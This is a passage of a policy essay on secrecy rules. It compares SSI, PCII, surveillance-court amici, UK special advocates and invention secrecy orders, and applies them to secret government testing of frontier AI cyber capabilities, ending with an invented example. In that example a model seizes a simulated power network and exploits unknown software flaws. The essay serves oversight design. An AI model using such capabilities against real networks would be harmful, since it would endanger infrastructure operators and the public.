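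Since October 2009, the law has banned using the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) label to hide lawbreaking, mistakes or embarrassment, and almost the same ban applies to classification. Congress meant the SSI ban to bind companies as well as agencies, but it added no penalty and appointed nobody outside the agencies to enforce it.

### Evidence of misuse

The House Oversight Committee's *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents* (2014), a bipartisan staff report, found that TSA officials had hidden harmless information and released sensitive information when it suited them. In 2009, several news organisations requested a video of Congressman Jason Chaffetz at airport screening. The TSA's Sensitive Security Information (SSI) Office, whose career staff advise on designations, found no SSI in the video. Other officials overruled the office and blurred the part where a screener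 patted Chaffetz down.

Andrew Colsky, who had run the SSI Office, also testified that senior officials pressed staff to mark embarrassing records as SSI. The records concerned whether body scanners could store images of passengers. Some of his account was second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the emails about the video.

TSA press officers gave journalists information about air marshals, the armed officers who travel undercover on passenger flights, even though the SSI Office wanted to protect it. In 2008 the agency posted body scanner images on its blog that the office had already designated as SSI. TSA later withheld 2,000 scanner images from a privacy group that requested them under FOIA.

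Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA, defended one of the air marshal disclosures as good for security and within his authority. The office's former deputy director accepted that the agency's leaders could make such decisions, but complained that they did not promptly record them, so staff could not tell which similar images they still had to protect. An AI regulator could create the same problem by publicising a favoured developer's good result while calling another developer's scores too sensitive to release.

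The committee had some stake in the matter, since its investigation began after DHS accused Chaffetz, who chaired one of its subcommittees, of unlawfully disclosing SSI. But Roth (2017), DHS's Inspector General and an independent watchdog within the department, reached similar conclusions in his testimony, *Transparency at TSA*. He said the TSA had asked him to delete a sentence about its faster screening lanes: "Passengers are not required to remove shoes, belts, laptops, liquids, or gels." The agency gave way when he pointed out that this information was on its own website.

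A dispute over an audit of computer security at New York's JFK airport was harder to resolve. Roth's office sent out a draft in July 2014, and in October the TSA marked several passages as SSI, including details like those he had already published about other airports. He challenged the markings in two letters to the head of the TSA. In January 2015 the SSI Office, which had made the original decision, refused to change it. The head of the TSA had the final say on appeals within DHS, so Roth could not appeal to anyone independent.

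Most of the committee's examples date from before the 2009 ban, but the JFK dispute came five years after it. GAO also concluded in 2007 that DHS had addressed its earlier recommendations on SSI. Its review focused on policies, training and controls, which can look sound even when officials make bad decisions about individual documents. In December 2021 Congress ordered the TSA to give reasonable security justifications for SSI designations and to track challenges to them, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints laws and regulations. That provision did not create an outside appeal either.

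Roth had seen the full JFK report, so he could tell that the redactions were unnecessary, but he could not publish the redacted text. A cleared outsider who checks an AI regulator would have the same problem unless someone independent could order the text's release.

### The air marshal who went to the press

Robert MacLean was an air marshal in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the TSA briefed him and his colleagues on a plot to hijack passenger aircraft. A few days later it texted him that it was cancelling all overnight missions from the city until early August. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. An agent in the Inspector General's office said nothing could be done, so MacLean told a reporter at MSNBC. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA reversed them. In 2006 it fired him for disclosing sensitive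 security information (SSI).

Federal law protects government employees who reveal lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or disclosures of information that a presidential order keeps secret for defence or foreign policy reasons. MacLean had broken a TSA regulation, and in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a regulation counted as "law". Seven of the nine justices decided that it did not and ruled for MacLean.

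Chief Justice John Roberts noted that Congress had used "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same sentence, so "law" alone must mean something narrower. Otherwise, an agency could remove its employees' protection by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. He then rejected the argument that the statute behind the regulation prohibited the disclosure. The statute required the TSA to ban disclosures that the agency decided would harm transport security, so any ban depended on the TSA's decision.

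Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed with the majority about regulations but thought Congress itself had banned such disclosures when it ordered the TSA to act. She pointed out that Congress could reverse the result with a small change of wording.

The government warned that the ruling would let any of the TSA's 60,000 employees reveal secrets based on incomplete information. Roberts called this a legitimate concern, but one for Congress or the president to address. The objection is serious because MacLean's disclosure could have told hijackers which flights were unguarded. But the disclosure also led the TSA to put marshals back on those flights.

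Congress would face the same choice in a law on secret AI evaluations. If the statute itself banned disclosure, an employee of the Commerce Department's testing centre who told a reporter about an ignored danger could lose whistleblower protection. If Congress left the ban to a regulation, the employee could keep that protection, provided the information was not classified. Neither choice would help the NSA staff who run the classified benchmark, because Congress has exempted the NSA from these whistleblower provisions. A statute could ban the release of working attacks and still protect employees who take their concerns to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

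### Access for people in lawsuits

Some victims of the 11 September attacks and their families sued the airlines and the government over airport security. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006) reported that the case had moved at a "glacial pace" because the TSA would not disclose much of the SSI the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted. The 2006 law that contains the three-year rule also gave litigants like these a way to see SSI.

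A party to a civil case in federal district court who wants access to the information must show that they have a substantial need for it and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. They or their lawyer then go through a criminal records check and a terrorism check, like those for aviation workers. The judge sets the terms of access in a protective order, and anyone who breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $50,000 per violation. The government can prevent access by showing that it would risk harming the nation, and can appeal immediately if the judge grants access.

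GAO counted nine civil cases in which people sought sensitive security information (SSI) in roughly the first year of this access route. In one, the TSA released part of the material and withheld the rest as too sensitive or irrelevant. The route was still in use in 2025, when plaintiffs in a Massachusetts case cited it in a filing reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

This is a stronger right than Mothers for Peace had in the nuclear case, where no statute required a closed hearing. If a hospital sued an AI developer after an attack, a similar provision could let the hospital's lawyer read the evaluation. But it would not help a researcher who doubted the regulator's tests and had no lawsuit.

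### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme, companies give information to the government. Infrastructure owners were reluctant to report weaknesses because the public might learn of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information*. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 therefore protects what they submit voluntarily.

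A company must ask for protection and certify that the information is not customarily public, according to DHS's *Required Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Regulation Statements*. Staff then check whether the submission qualifies. CISA's *PCII Program Overview* (2024) lists protections against release under FOIA, disclosure by state and local governments, and use in regulatory proceedings and civil lawsuits.

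If a water company reports that hackers could reach its pump controls, a journalist cannot get the report through FOIA, and a regulator cannot use it to fine the company. The company's identity is also protected. But a regulator or an injured customer can obtain the underlying facts from the company by other legal means, such as an inspection or a court order, so the company cannot shield its own records by sending the government a copy.

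This reduces but does not eliminate the risk that companies will submit material to bury it. Someone who doesn't know a weakness exists is unlikely to ask for the records, and Bayer's use of SSI shows that a company may try to use security rules to avoid an awkward debate. Protection also does not expire. According to DHS, officials can remove it if they discover that the information was customarily public when they approved the protection, and the company can ask them to remove it.

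It is unclear how much extra reporting the public gets in return. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006) reports that the programme had trained about 750 users to handle the information, and urges DHS to encourage wider use, but that figure doesn't measure how much companies submitted. According to GAO findings quoted in beSpacific's *GAO Reports on Continued Obstacles to Critical Infrastructure Info Sharing*, companies still distrusted the programme, and DHS needed to assure them that it would protect their information and tell them who could see it. DHS later let companies submit through other agencies and allowed the programme's manager to approve whole classes of information in advance. These changes make reporting easier but reduce the chance that someone will notice an improper submission.

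### What would suit AI evaluations

PCII's protections would suit a developer that voluntarily reports a flaw its model has found in power station software, because the developer might otherwise say nothing. The protections would be much harder to justify for results that a developer already has to give a regulator. A general score on a simulated network might not qualify anyway, since it does not describe a weakness in any real infrastructure.

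SSI is a better model for sharing the finding. The regulator could tell power companies about the flaw without waiting for clearances, and keep the attack code in a more tightly controlled file. Instead of waiting for someone to ask after three years, it should also copy the automatic 12-month release for details that become less dangerous with time, with an exception for unpatched flaws.

The regulator should record its reasons whenever it withholds or selectively releases a result, so that outsiders can compare how it treats different developers. Disputes should go to a judge or another independent official who can order publication. The TSA had an office of specialists and a legal ban on withholding information to prevent embarrassment, but the agency's leaders could overrule the office, and nobody outside the agency could readily enforce the ban.

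## What the cases share, and a restricted pathway worked through

The table compares the nine cases on six questions. "Using the capability" includes selling it, so the column covers developers as well as spy agencies.

| Case | Is the rule itself secret? | Who decides | Does the decider use the capability? | How long secrecy lasts | Outsiders who can check | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
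| Classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Yes | NSA Director | Yes | No public end date | None named in the order | The order's text |
| Review framework in the FOIA lawsuit | Yes | The White House and other agencies | Parts of the government do | No end date | A federal judge | An index of withheld records, and leaks |
| AISI and CAISI | Partly, since AISI's policy gives no criteria for choosing results | The institutes, and reportedly the White House | No, but they work with agencies that do | Open-ended | A judge or the Information Commissioner | Selected scores and outlines of tests |
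| California, New York and Illinois laws | No | The developer | Yes | Open-ended | The Attorney General, by suing, and an Illinois auditor from 2028 | Redacted reports, usually with reasons |
| EU AI Act | No | The developer for the public summary, the AI Office for its own files | The developer does | Open-ended | Appointed experts and the scientific panel | At most a high-level summary |
| Nuclear plant security | Half of it | NRC | No | Mostly open-ended | Some challengers in licensing cases | The general threat and annual totals |
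| Bird flu papers | No binding rule existed | The journals, on a board's advice | No, but the board's overseer had funded the work | Five to six months | The board and the WHO's group | Both papers in full |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Not since 2017 | A board of ten agencies | Several of them do | Until the board discloses, with a yearly review | Intelligence committees, which see totals | Flaws disclosed and patched each year |
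| SSI and PCII | No | TSA, companies and programme staff | No | From 12 months to indefinitely | Inspectors general and some litigants | Some older findings |

Most of these systems publish the rule and keep only its application secret. Anyone can read what a Californian developer may redact or which factors the Equities Review Board considers. The two clearest exceptions come from Executive Order 14409. The NRC's 2003 changes to its design basis threat and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process also began in secret. Lawsuits helped to open up both, which gives Protect Democracy some reason for hope. But a framework made public after several years would probably describe tests no longer in use.

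The people who decide on secrecy often gain from it. The NSA can exploit what it withholds, and a developer can sell a model more easily if a bad result stays hidden. Removing this conflict of interest helps but is not enough. The TSA had no use for a video of a congressman's screening, but its officials still blurred it.

Secrecy also tends to continue until someone acts to end it. The TSA's 12-month limit on withholding some inspection findings is the clearest exception. The classification rules require an end date too, but the public does not know the NSA's date for the benchmark.

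Outsiders more often check whether secrecy is lawful than whether the evaluation was sound. A FOIA judge, for example, decides only whether the exemption applies. The flu board, the EU's scientific panel and experts for people contesting a reactor licence can examine the substance, but their influence is limited. The AI Office can decline to act on the panel's alert, and the NRC refused Mothers for Peace a closed hearing.

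These nine cases are not a random sample, because secrecy that worked quietly, or that nobody has discovered, leaves little to compare. The patterns are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Friends of the surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may spy on particular targets for foreign intelligence. It usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015, a statute has provided for security-cleared outsiders, called *amici curiae* (friends of the court), who can give the judges independent arguments or explain technology. The court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists both lawyers and technical specialists from security companies, and an AI regulator would need both kinds of expert.

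The court must appoint an amicus when it thinks an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 Congress added a similar duty for yearly reviews of Section 702, a programme for collecting foreigners' communications, but also made an exception where an appointment would cause undue delay. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, although surveillance the court had already approved could continue.

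The main weakness is that the court itself decides when it needs an amicus. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. Many applications depend on facts about one target and raise no new legal question, which makes the low number of appointments less worrying. The judges also challenge applications without an amicus. In 2025 they changed, partly denied or wholly denied 100 of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

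However, a regulator should not copy the novelty test, because an AI evaluation can go wrong without raising a novel question of law, for example through a misconfigured router or a model that cheats. Appointing a cleared reviewer for every model near the threshold would avoid relying on the regulator to notice its own mistake.

The 2015 law also requires the government to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as practicable. If officials cannot safely publish an opinion, they must publish a summary of its legal interpretation. In July 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, released a redacted January opinion in which the court had refused to allow a proposed use of a surveillance technique (ODNI, 2025). Readers could learn that the court had found the request unlawful without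 learning everything about the technique.

Publication is slow compared with the pace of AI development. A March 2025 order renewing Section 702 surveillance was not published until that September, according to ODNI. If a regulator took six months to explain how it interprets its threshold, several models might go through review in the meantime. The regulator could publish a short statement of its interpretation first and the full reasoning later.

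### Special advocates and the gist of a case

British courts sometimes decide a case on evidence that one side is not allowed to see. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, then represents the excluded party in the closed part of the hearing. Advocates can test the government's evidence and argue that more of it should be disclosed. They take instructions from the party only before they see the closed material, as Sir Anthony Clarke explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). Afterwards they need permission to communicate with the party, in case they reveal any of that material.

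The leading decision on what the excluded party must know is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). It concerned three men under control orders, which severely restricted the movements of people the government suspected of involvement in terrorism. A judge had found that the essence of the allegations against AF was in the closed material and that AF did not know what it was. Nine judges allowed the men's appeals, following a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights earlier that year.

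The excluded person must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. The government can withhold its sources and the details. If it alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. But if the open case consists only of general assertions, the government cannot win on closed evidence alone, however strong.

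The judges disagreed about whether this rule was wise. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had warned that it is "seductively easy" to believe a case is unanswerable after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips thought experienced judges could sometimes tell that disclosure would make no difference. He still saw good reasons for the rule, because some innocent explanations are known only to the accused and the public should not have to take justice on trust. Lord Hoffmann followed the European ruling reluctantly. In his experience, evidence that looked irrefutable usually turned out to be irrefutable, and he feared the ruling might destroy the system of control orders.

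If a judge orders disclosure under this duty and the minister refuses, the minister may have to stop relying on the material, and the control order fails if the material was crucial. Baroness Hale observed in an earlier case that authorities under this kind of pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

Without the client's help, even a good special advocate can look for contradictions or suggest an innocent inference, but cannot supply a fact that only the client knows. The duty to give a gist depends on what is at stake. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance was not automatically entitled to a gist in his discrimination claim. An AI developer facing a few weeks' delay could not count on one either, so legislators would have to write the duty into the statute.

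A gist would suit the American benchmark. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers can decline to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment of their models and may never learn the result. A developer that learns only that its model "crossed the threshold" can do little but deny it. If the NSA adds that the model used a stolen employee account to reach a backup server, the developer can check whether something in its own software made that easy.

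### One-year secrecy orders on inventions

Classification does not normally cover what a private company produces with its own staff and money, but the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep patent applications for such work secret. If the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both publication and the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Each order normally lasts a year, and the government can renew it. Owners can seek compensation for the damage an order causes.

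The act requires an official to consider a particular document, which the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons does not. A similar order could cover a developer's own transcripts of a successful attack without restricting everyone who asks a model to look for software flaws.

In practice the yearly limit has very little effect. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024.

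| Fiscal year | New orders | Rescinded orders | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In 2024 the government rescinded about one in 150 of the orders it had carried over from the year before. At that rate, roughly half of them would still be in force a century later. Some may protect weapons designs that stay sensitive for decades, but outsiders can't judge this without the government's current criteria, which it had not released when the Federation of American Scientists looked at the 2018 figures.

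The most recent total, 6,543, comes from a weaker source, a short video talk by patent attorney Hansen (2026) titled *Your patent sucks*. Hansen also reported 18 new orders on private inventions in fiscal 2025, while the 2024 figures list no new ones. Such orders raise the hardest free-speech questions because the government has no property interest in the invention.

Compensation is also of limited use. Hansen points out that an inventor must prove a non-speculative loss, which is difficult when the order has kept the invention off the market. An AI company would have the same problem if it claimed that a secret transcript could have become a profitable security product.

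An AI law could keep the one-year order but make it harder to renew. It could require new written reasons from an official who did not issue the original order, and the order could lapse permanently after two renewals unless a judge agreed to extend it.

### Public reports with a classified annex

An agency can also report to the legislature in two parts, with an open report for everyone and a classified annex for members and staff allowed to see it. The surveillance court's annual statistics work this way. For 2018, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts left two figures out of the public version and gave them to Congress in a classified one. Some legislators could therefore check the complete numbers, while the public got most of them.

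The executive branch generally decides what goes into the annex, and it can be too cautious. When the court's report for 2024 first appeared, the Justice Department had classified how many Section 702 certifications the government had submitted and how many were still pending. By June 2025 the executive branch no longer considered either figure classified, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Legislators who had seen the numbers earlier could not simply announce that the secrecy was unnecessary. They may also lack the time or technical staff to examine an annex closely.

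The open part can still reveal a lot. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that the government had 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. These totals show the scale of the surveillance without naming a target. The Justice Department reports some other figures as ranges, such as 500 to 999 people under electronic surveillance orders. An AI regulator could use ranges to make individual developers harder to identify.

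Totals need explanations, though. The number of Americans whose identities the NSA revealed to other agencies on request almost doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers' attempts to compromise American infrastructure. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that the NSA had become much less careful about privacy.

### An illustration: thirty days with an invented model

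Everything in this illustration is invented, including the developer, Larch, and its model, Heron. The pathway combines existing US law with several powers that Congress would have to create. Larch must notify a civilian regulator before releasing a model that may cross the threshold. The NSA builds and runs the test, but the regulator decides the result because the NSA is the agency most interested in using the model.

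The public threshold covers any model that "can take control of a hardened company network without human help". The secret numerical version is at least three successes in ten runs. This rule separates weak models from strong ones fairly well. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would meet the threshold by luck in about 7% of ten-run tests, and one that succeeds half the time would miss it in about 5%. A model with a true success rate of 30% would meet it in only about 62% of tests, so a close result justifies more runs.

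On day 1, a Monday, Larch gives notice and hands over Heron, along with its own test results and elicitation tools. The regulator appoints a cleared reviewer to look for mistakes in the test and for unnecessary secrecy. The reviewer could come from one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants as assessors, but should report to a congressional committee as well as the regulator.

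The NSA finishes ten runs on the simulated network of a power company by day 12, and Heron takes control in six. On day 9 it exploits an unknown flaw in an open-source file-sharing program that hospitals also use. On day 11 it exploits another in power station control software. The NSA tells each program's maker about the flaw the day after Heron exploits it.

On day 22 the regulator gives Larch a provisional verdict and a gist, which explains that Heron used an employee's account to reach a backup server. Larch's engineers realise that they may have left an administrator password in the tools they supplied. They tell a special advocate, who then reads the transcripts and finds that one of the six successful runs used the password. The regulator discounts that run, but the five remaining successes are still above the threshold, and the verdict becomes final on day 30. Larch gives Heron to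 trusted partners on day 31 and plans a general release a month later.

The table follows each output. An asterisk marks a legal ground that Congress would have to create.

| Output | Who receives it, and when | Ground for withholding | Public summary on day 31 | Who can contest | When secrecy lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's own scores | Regulator and reviewer, day 1 | FOIA Exemption 4 | A reference to Larch's Californian report, which gives them | FOIA requesters | Day 31 |
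| Larch's own attack transcripts | Regulator and reviewer, day 1 | One-year secrecy order* | Nothing | Larch, in court | After a year, unless the regulator renews the order |
| Test tasks and numerical threshold | Regulator and reviewer, day 1; advocate, day 24 | Classification | The threshold in words and the type of network | Reviewer; anyone can request declassification | When the NSA retires the test |
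| Prompts and tools | Regulator and reviewer, day 1 | Exemption 4 for Larch's, classification for the NSA's | Number of runs, computing budget and state of the safeguards | Reviewer; FOIA requesters | For the NSA's, when it retires the test; Larch's can stay trade secrets |
| NSA's exact score | Regulator and reviewer, day 12; advocate, day 24 | Classification | "At least half of ten runs" | Larch, through the advocate | When the NSA retires the test |
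| NSA's transcripts | Regulator and reviewer, day 12; advocate, day 24 | Classification | A note that the reviewer read all ten | Reviewer and advocate | After the test is retired and both flaws have patches |
| File-sharing flaw | Maintainers, day 10 | Exemption 3, through the NSA's own statute | A standard sentence about flaws | Reviewer; FOIA requesters | Day 54, 30 days after the patch |
| Power station flaw | Manufacturer, day 12; power companies, a warning without attack details, day 15 | Exemption 3; a restricted category for the warning* | The same standard sentence | Reviewer; FOIA requesters | Day 105, 30 days after the patch |
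| Verdict | Larch, day 22 and finally day 30 | Exemption 4, since it would reveal an unreleased product | The full verdict | Larch; reviewer | Day 31 |
| Required safeguards | Larch, day 30 | Restricted category for the details* | A general description | Larch; reviewer | After a year, or earlier if Larch replaces them |

The NSA cannot treat the flaws themselves as classified when it sends them to maintainers who have no clearances. The National Security Agency Act still allows it to refuse a FOIA request. The classified transcripts go only to people with clearances.

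The public summary could be this short:

"Heron crosses the threshold for a covered frontier model. It took control of a simulated power company's network in at least half of ten runs, without human help and with its safeguards switched off. We discounted one run because of a leftover password. A cleared reviewer read all ten transcripts and agreed with the verdict. Larch must restrict who can use Heron's full cyber capabilities. A separate procedure covers any software flaws we find in testing."

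The regulator would also add the computing budget. It would give a range instead of the exact score so that readers cannot combine several summaries to work out the secret threshold. Models that succeed in fewer than half of their runs may fall on either side of the threshold, so publishing that range does not reveal where the threshold lies.

The last sentence of the summary appears whether or not a test finds any flaws. A count of the flaws would help readers, but if one summary mentioned two and the makers later announced only one patch, foreign governments might guess that the NSA had kept the other flaw secret. The regulator can publish the yearly total for all models as a range and put the exact number in a classified annex to its report to Congress. The open report would also give the number of tests, contested verdicts and reviewer objections.

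This pathway would be more burdensome than the current American arrangement. Larch has only a few days to answer the gist, and qualified reviewers with clearances are scarce. The regulator would also hold a valuable collection of secrets. But the leftover password shows why the extra people are needed, since the NSA could not have known that Larch put it there by accident, nor Larch that Heron used it.

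### The developer claims too much secrecy

Suppose Heron had taken over the network in seven of ten runs in Larch's own earlier test. On day 31, Larch blacks out this score in its Californian report and cites national security. The regulator sees immediately that the redaction is unjustified, because it has had the full results since day 1 and knows that the secrecy order covers only the transcripts. The regulator's summary also tells readers roughly how capable Heron is, so Larch gains little by hiding the score.

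California's Attorney General enforces the state law but has not seen the score. The federal regulator should therefore be allowed to tell the Attorney General that no federal rule required the redaction. It can do this without revealing the score.

The pathway would probably miss a test that Larch never reported. If Heron had done much worse damage in an earlier experiment and Larch left the results out of its notice, neither the regulator nor the reviewer would know to ask for them. An employee might report the omission or, from 2028, an Illinois auditor might find it. The regulator could make concealment riskier by requiring a senior executive to sign a list of every cyber test the company had run on the model.

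### The evaluator wants to keep a flaw

Suppose the NSA wants to use the power station flaw against a foreign network and does not tell the manufacturer on day 12. It has to submit the flaw to the Equities Review Board. Other agencies have until day 19 to object, and the specialists have until day 30 to reach a consensus. If they fail and the board votes for disclosure on day 45, the NSA should tell the manufacturer by day 54. The manufacturer would then learn of the flaw six weeks later than it otherwise would have, when trusted partners have already had Heron for more than three weeks.

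The delay is especially dangerous because the model that found the flaw is about to reach other users. If Heron had found it in two of the ten runs, and each partner's scan of the same software had the same 20% chance, ten independent scans would have an 89% chance of finding it. The NSA's case for keeping the flaw secret would therefore be weak unless it needed the flaw for only a few days. The board should have a much shorter deadline for flaws found by a model close to release.

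If the NSA doesn't submit the flaw, the reviewer can catch the omission by comparing the transcripts with the list of flaws sent to makers or the board. The reviewer could then tell the congressional committee. But if the board follows its rules and votes to keep the flaw secret, the reviewer can only object, and power companies may stay exposed.

The reviewer would miss a flaw that NSA hackers found by using Heron outside the official test. A complete log of everything the agency did with the model would close this gap but also reveal the agency's targets. A less revealing check is to count how much text Heron processed during the 30 days without recording its content. If the ten runs and their preparation accounted for only a small part of the total, the reviewer would have good reason to ask about the rest.

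### The developer releases the weights

In the last variation, Larch publishes Heron's trained parameters on day 18 for anyone to download. The regulator notices at once but cannot undo the release. Both software makers already know about their flaws, because the NSA told them without waiting for the verdict. But attackers still have six days before the file-sharing patch arrives on day 24, and 57 days before the power station patch arrives on day 75.

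The regulator should now publish what it knows instead of waiting for day 31. It can say that Heron appears to cross the threshold and that Larch has not yet had a chance to contest the result. The number of successes might later fall from six to five, but network operators need the warning more than they need the exact figure. Keeping Heron's general capability secret no longer protects anyone. The test tasks should stay secret because other models will be tested on them, and the transcripts should stay secret until users have patched both flaws.

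Power companies also need a stronger warning than the one they received on day 15. Some may have to disconnect the control software from outside networks until the patch is ready, even if this makes their stations harder to run.

If Larch gives no notice before releasing the weights, the pathway misses Heron until the model is public. The same would happen if the developer were foreign and outside the regulator's reach, or if the law exempted open-weight models, as the American framework reportedly does. A notice requirement for open-weight releases would at least give the regulator 30 days with domestic developers' models. To stop a dangerous release, the regulator would also need the power to delay it. It could start testing foreign models on the day of release and tell software makers about each flaw as soon as it found it.
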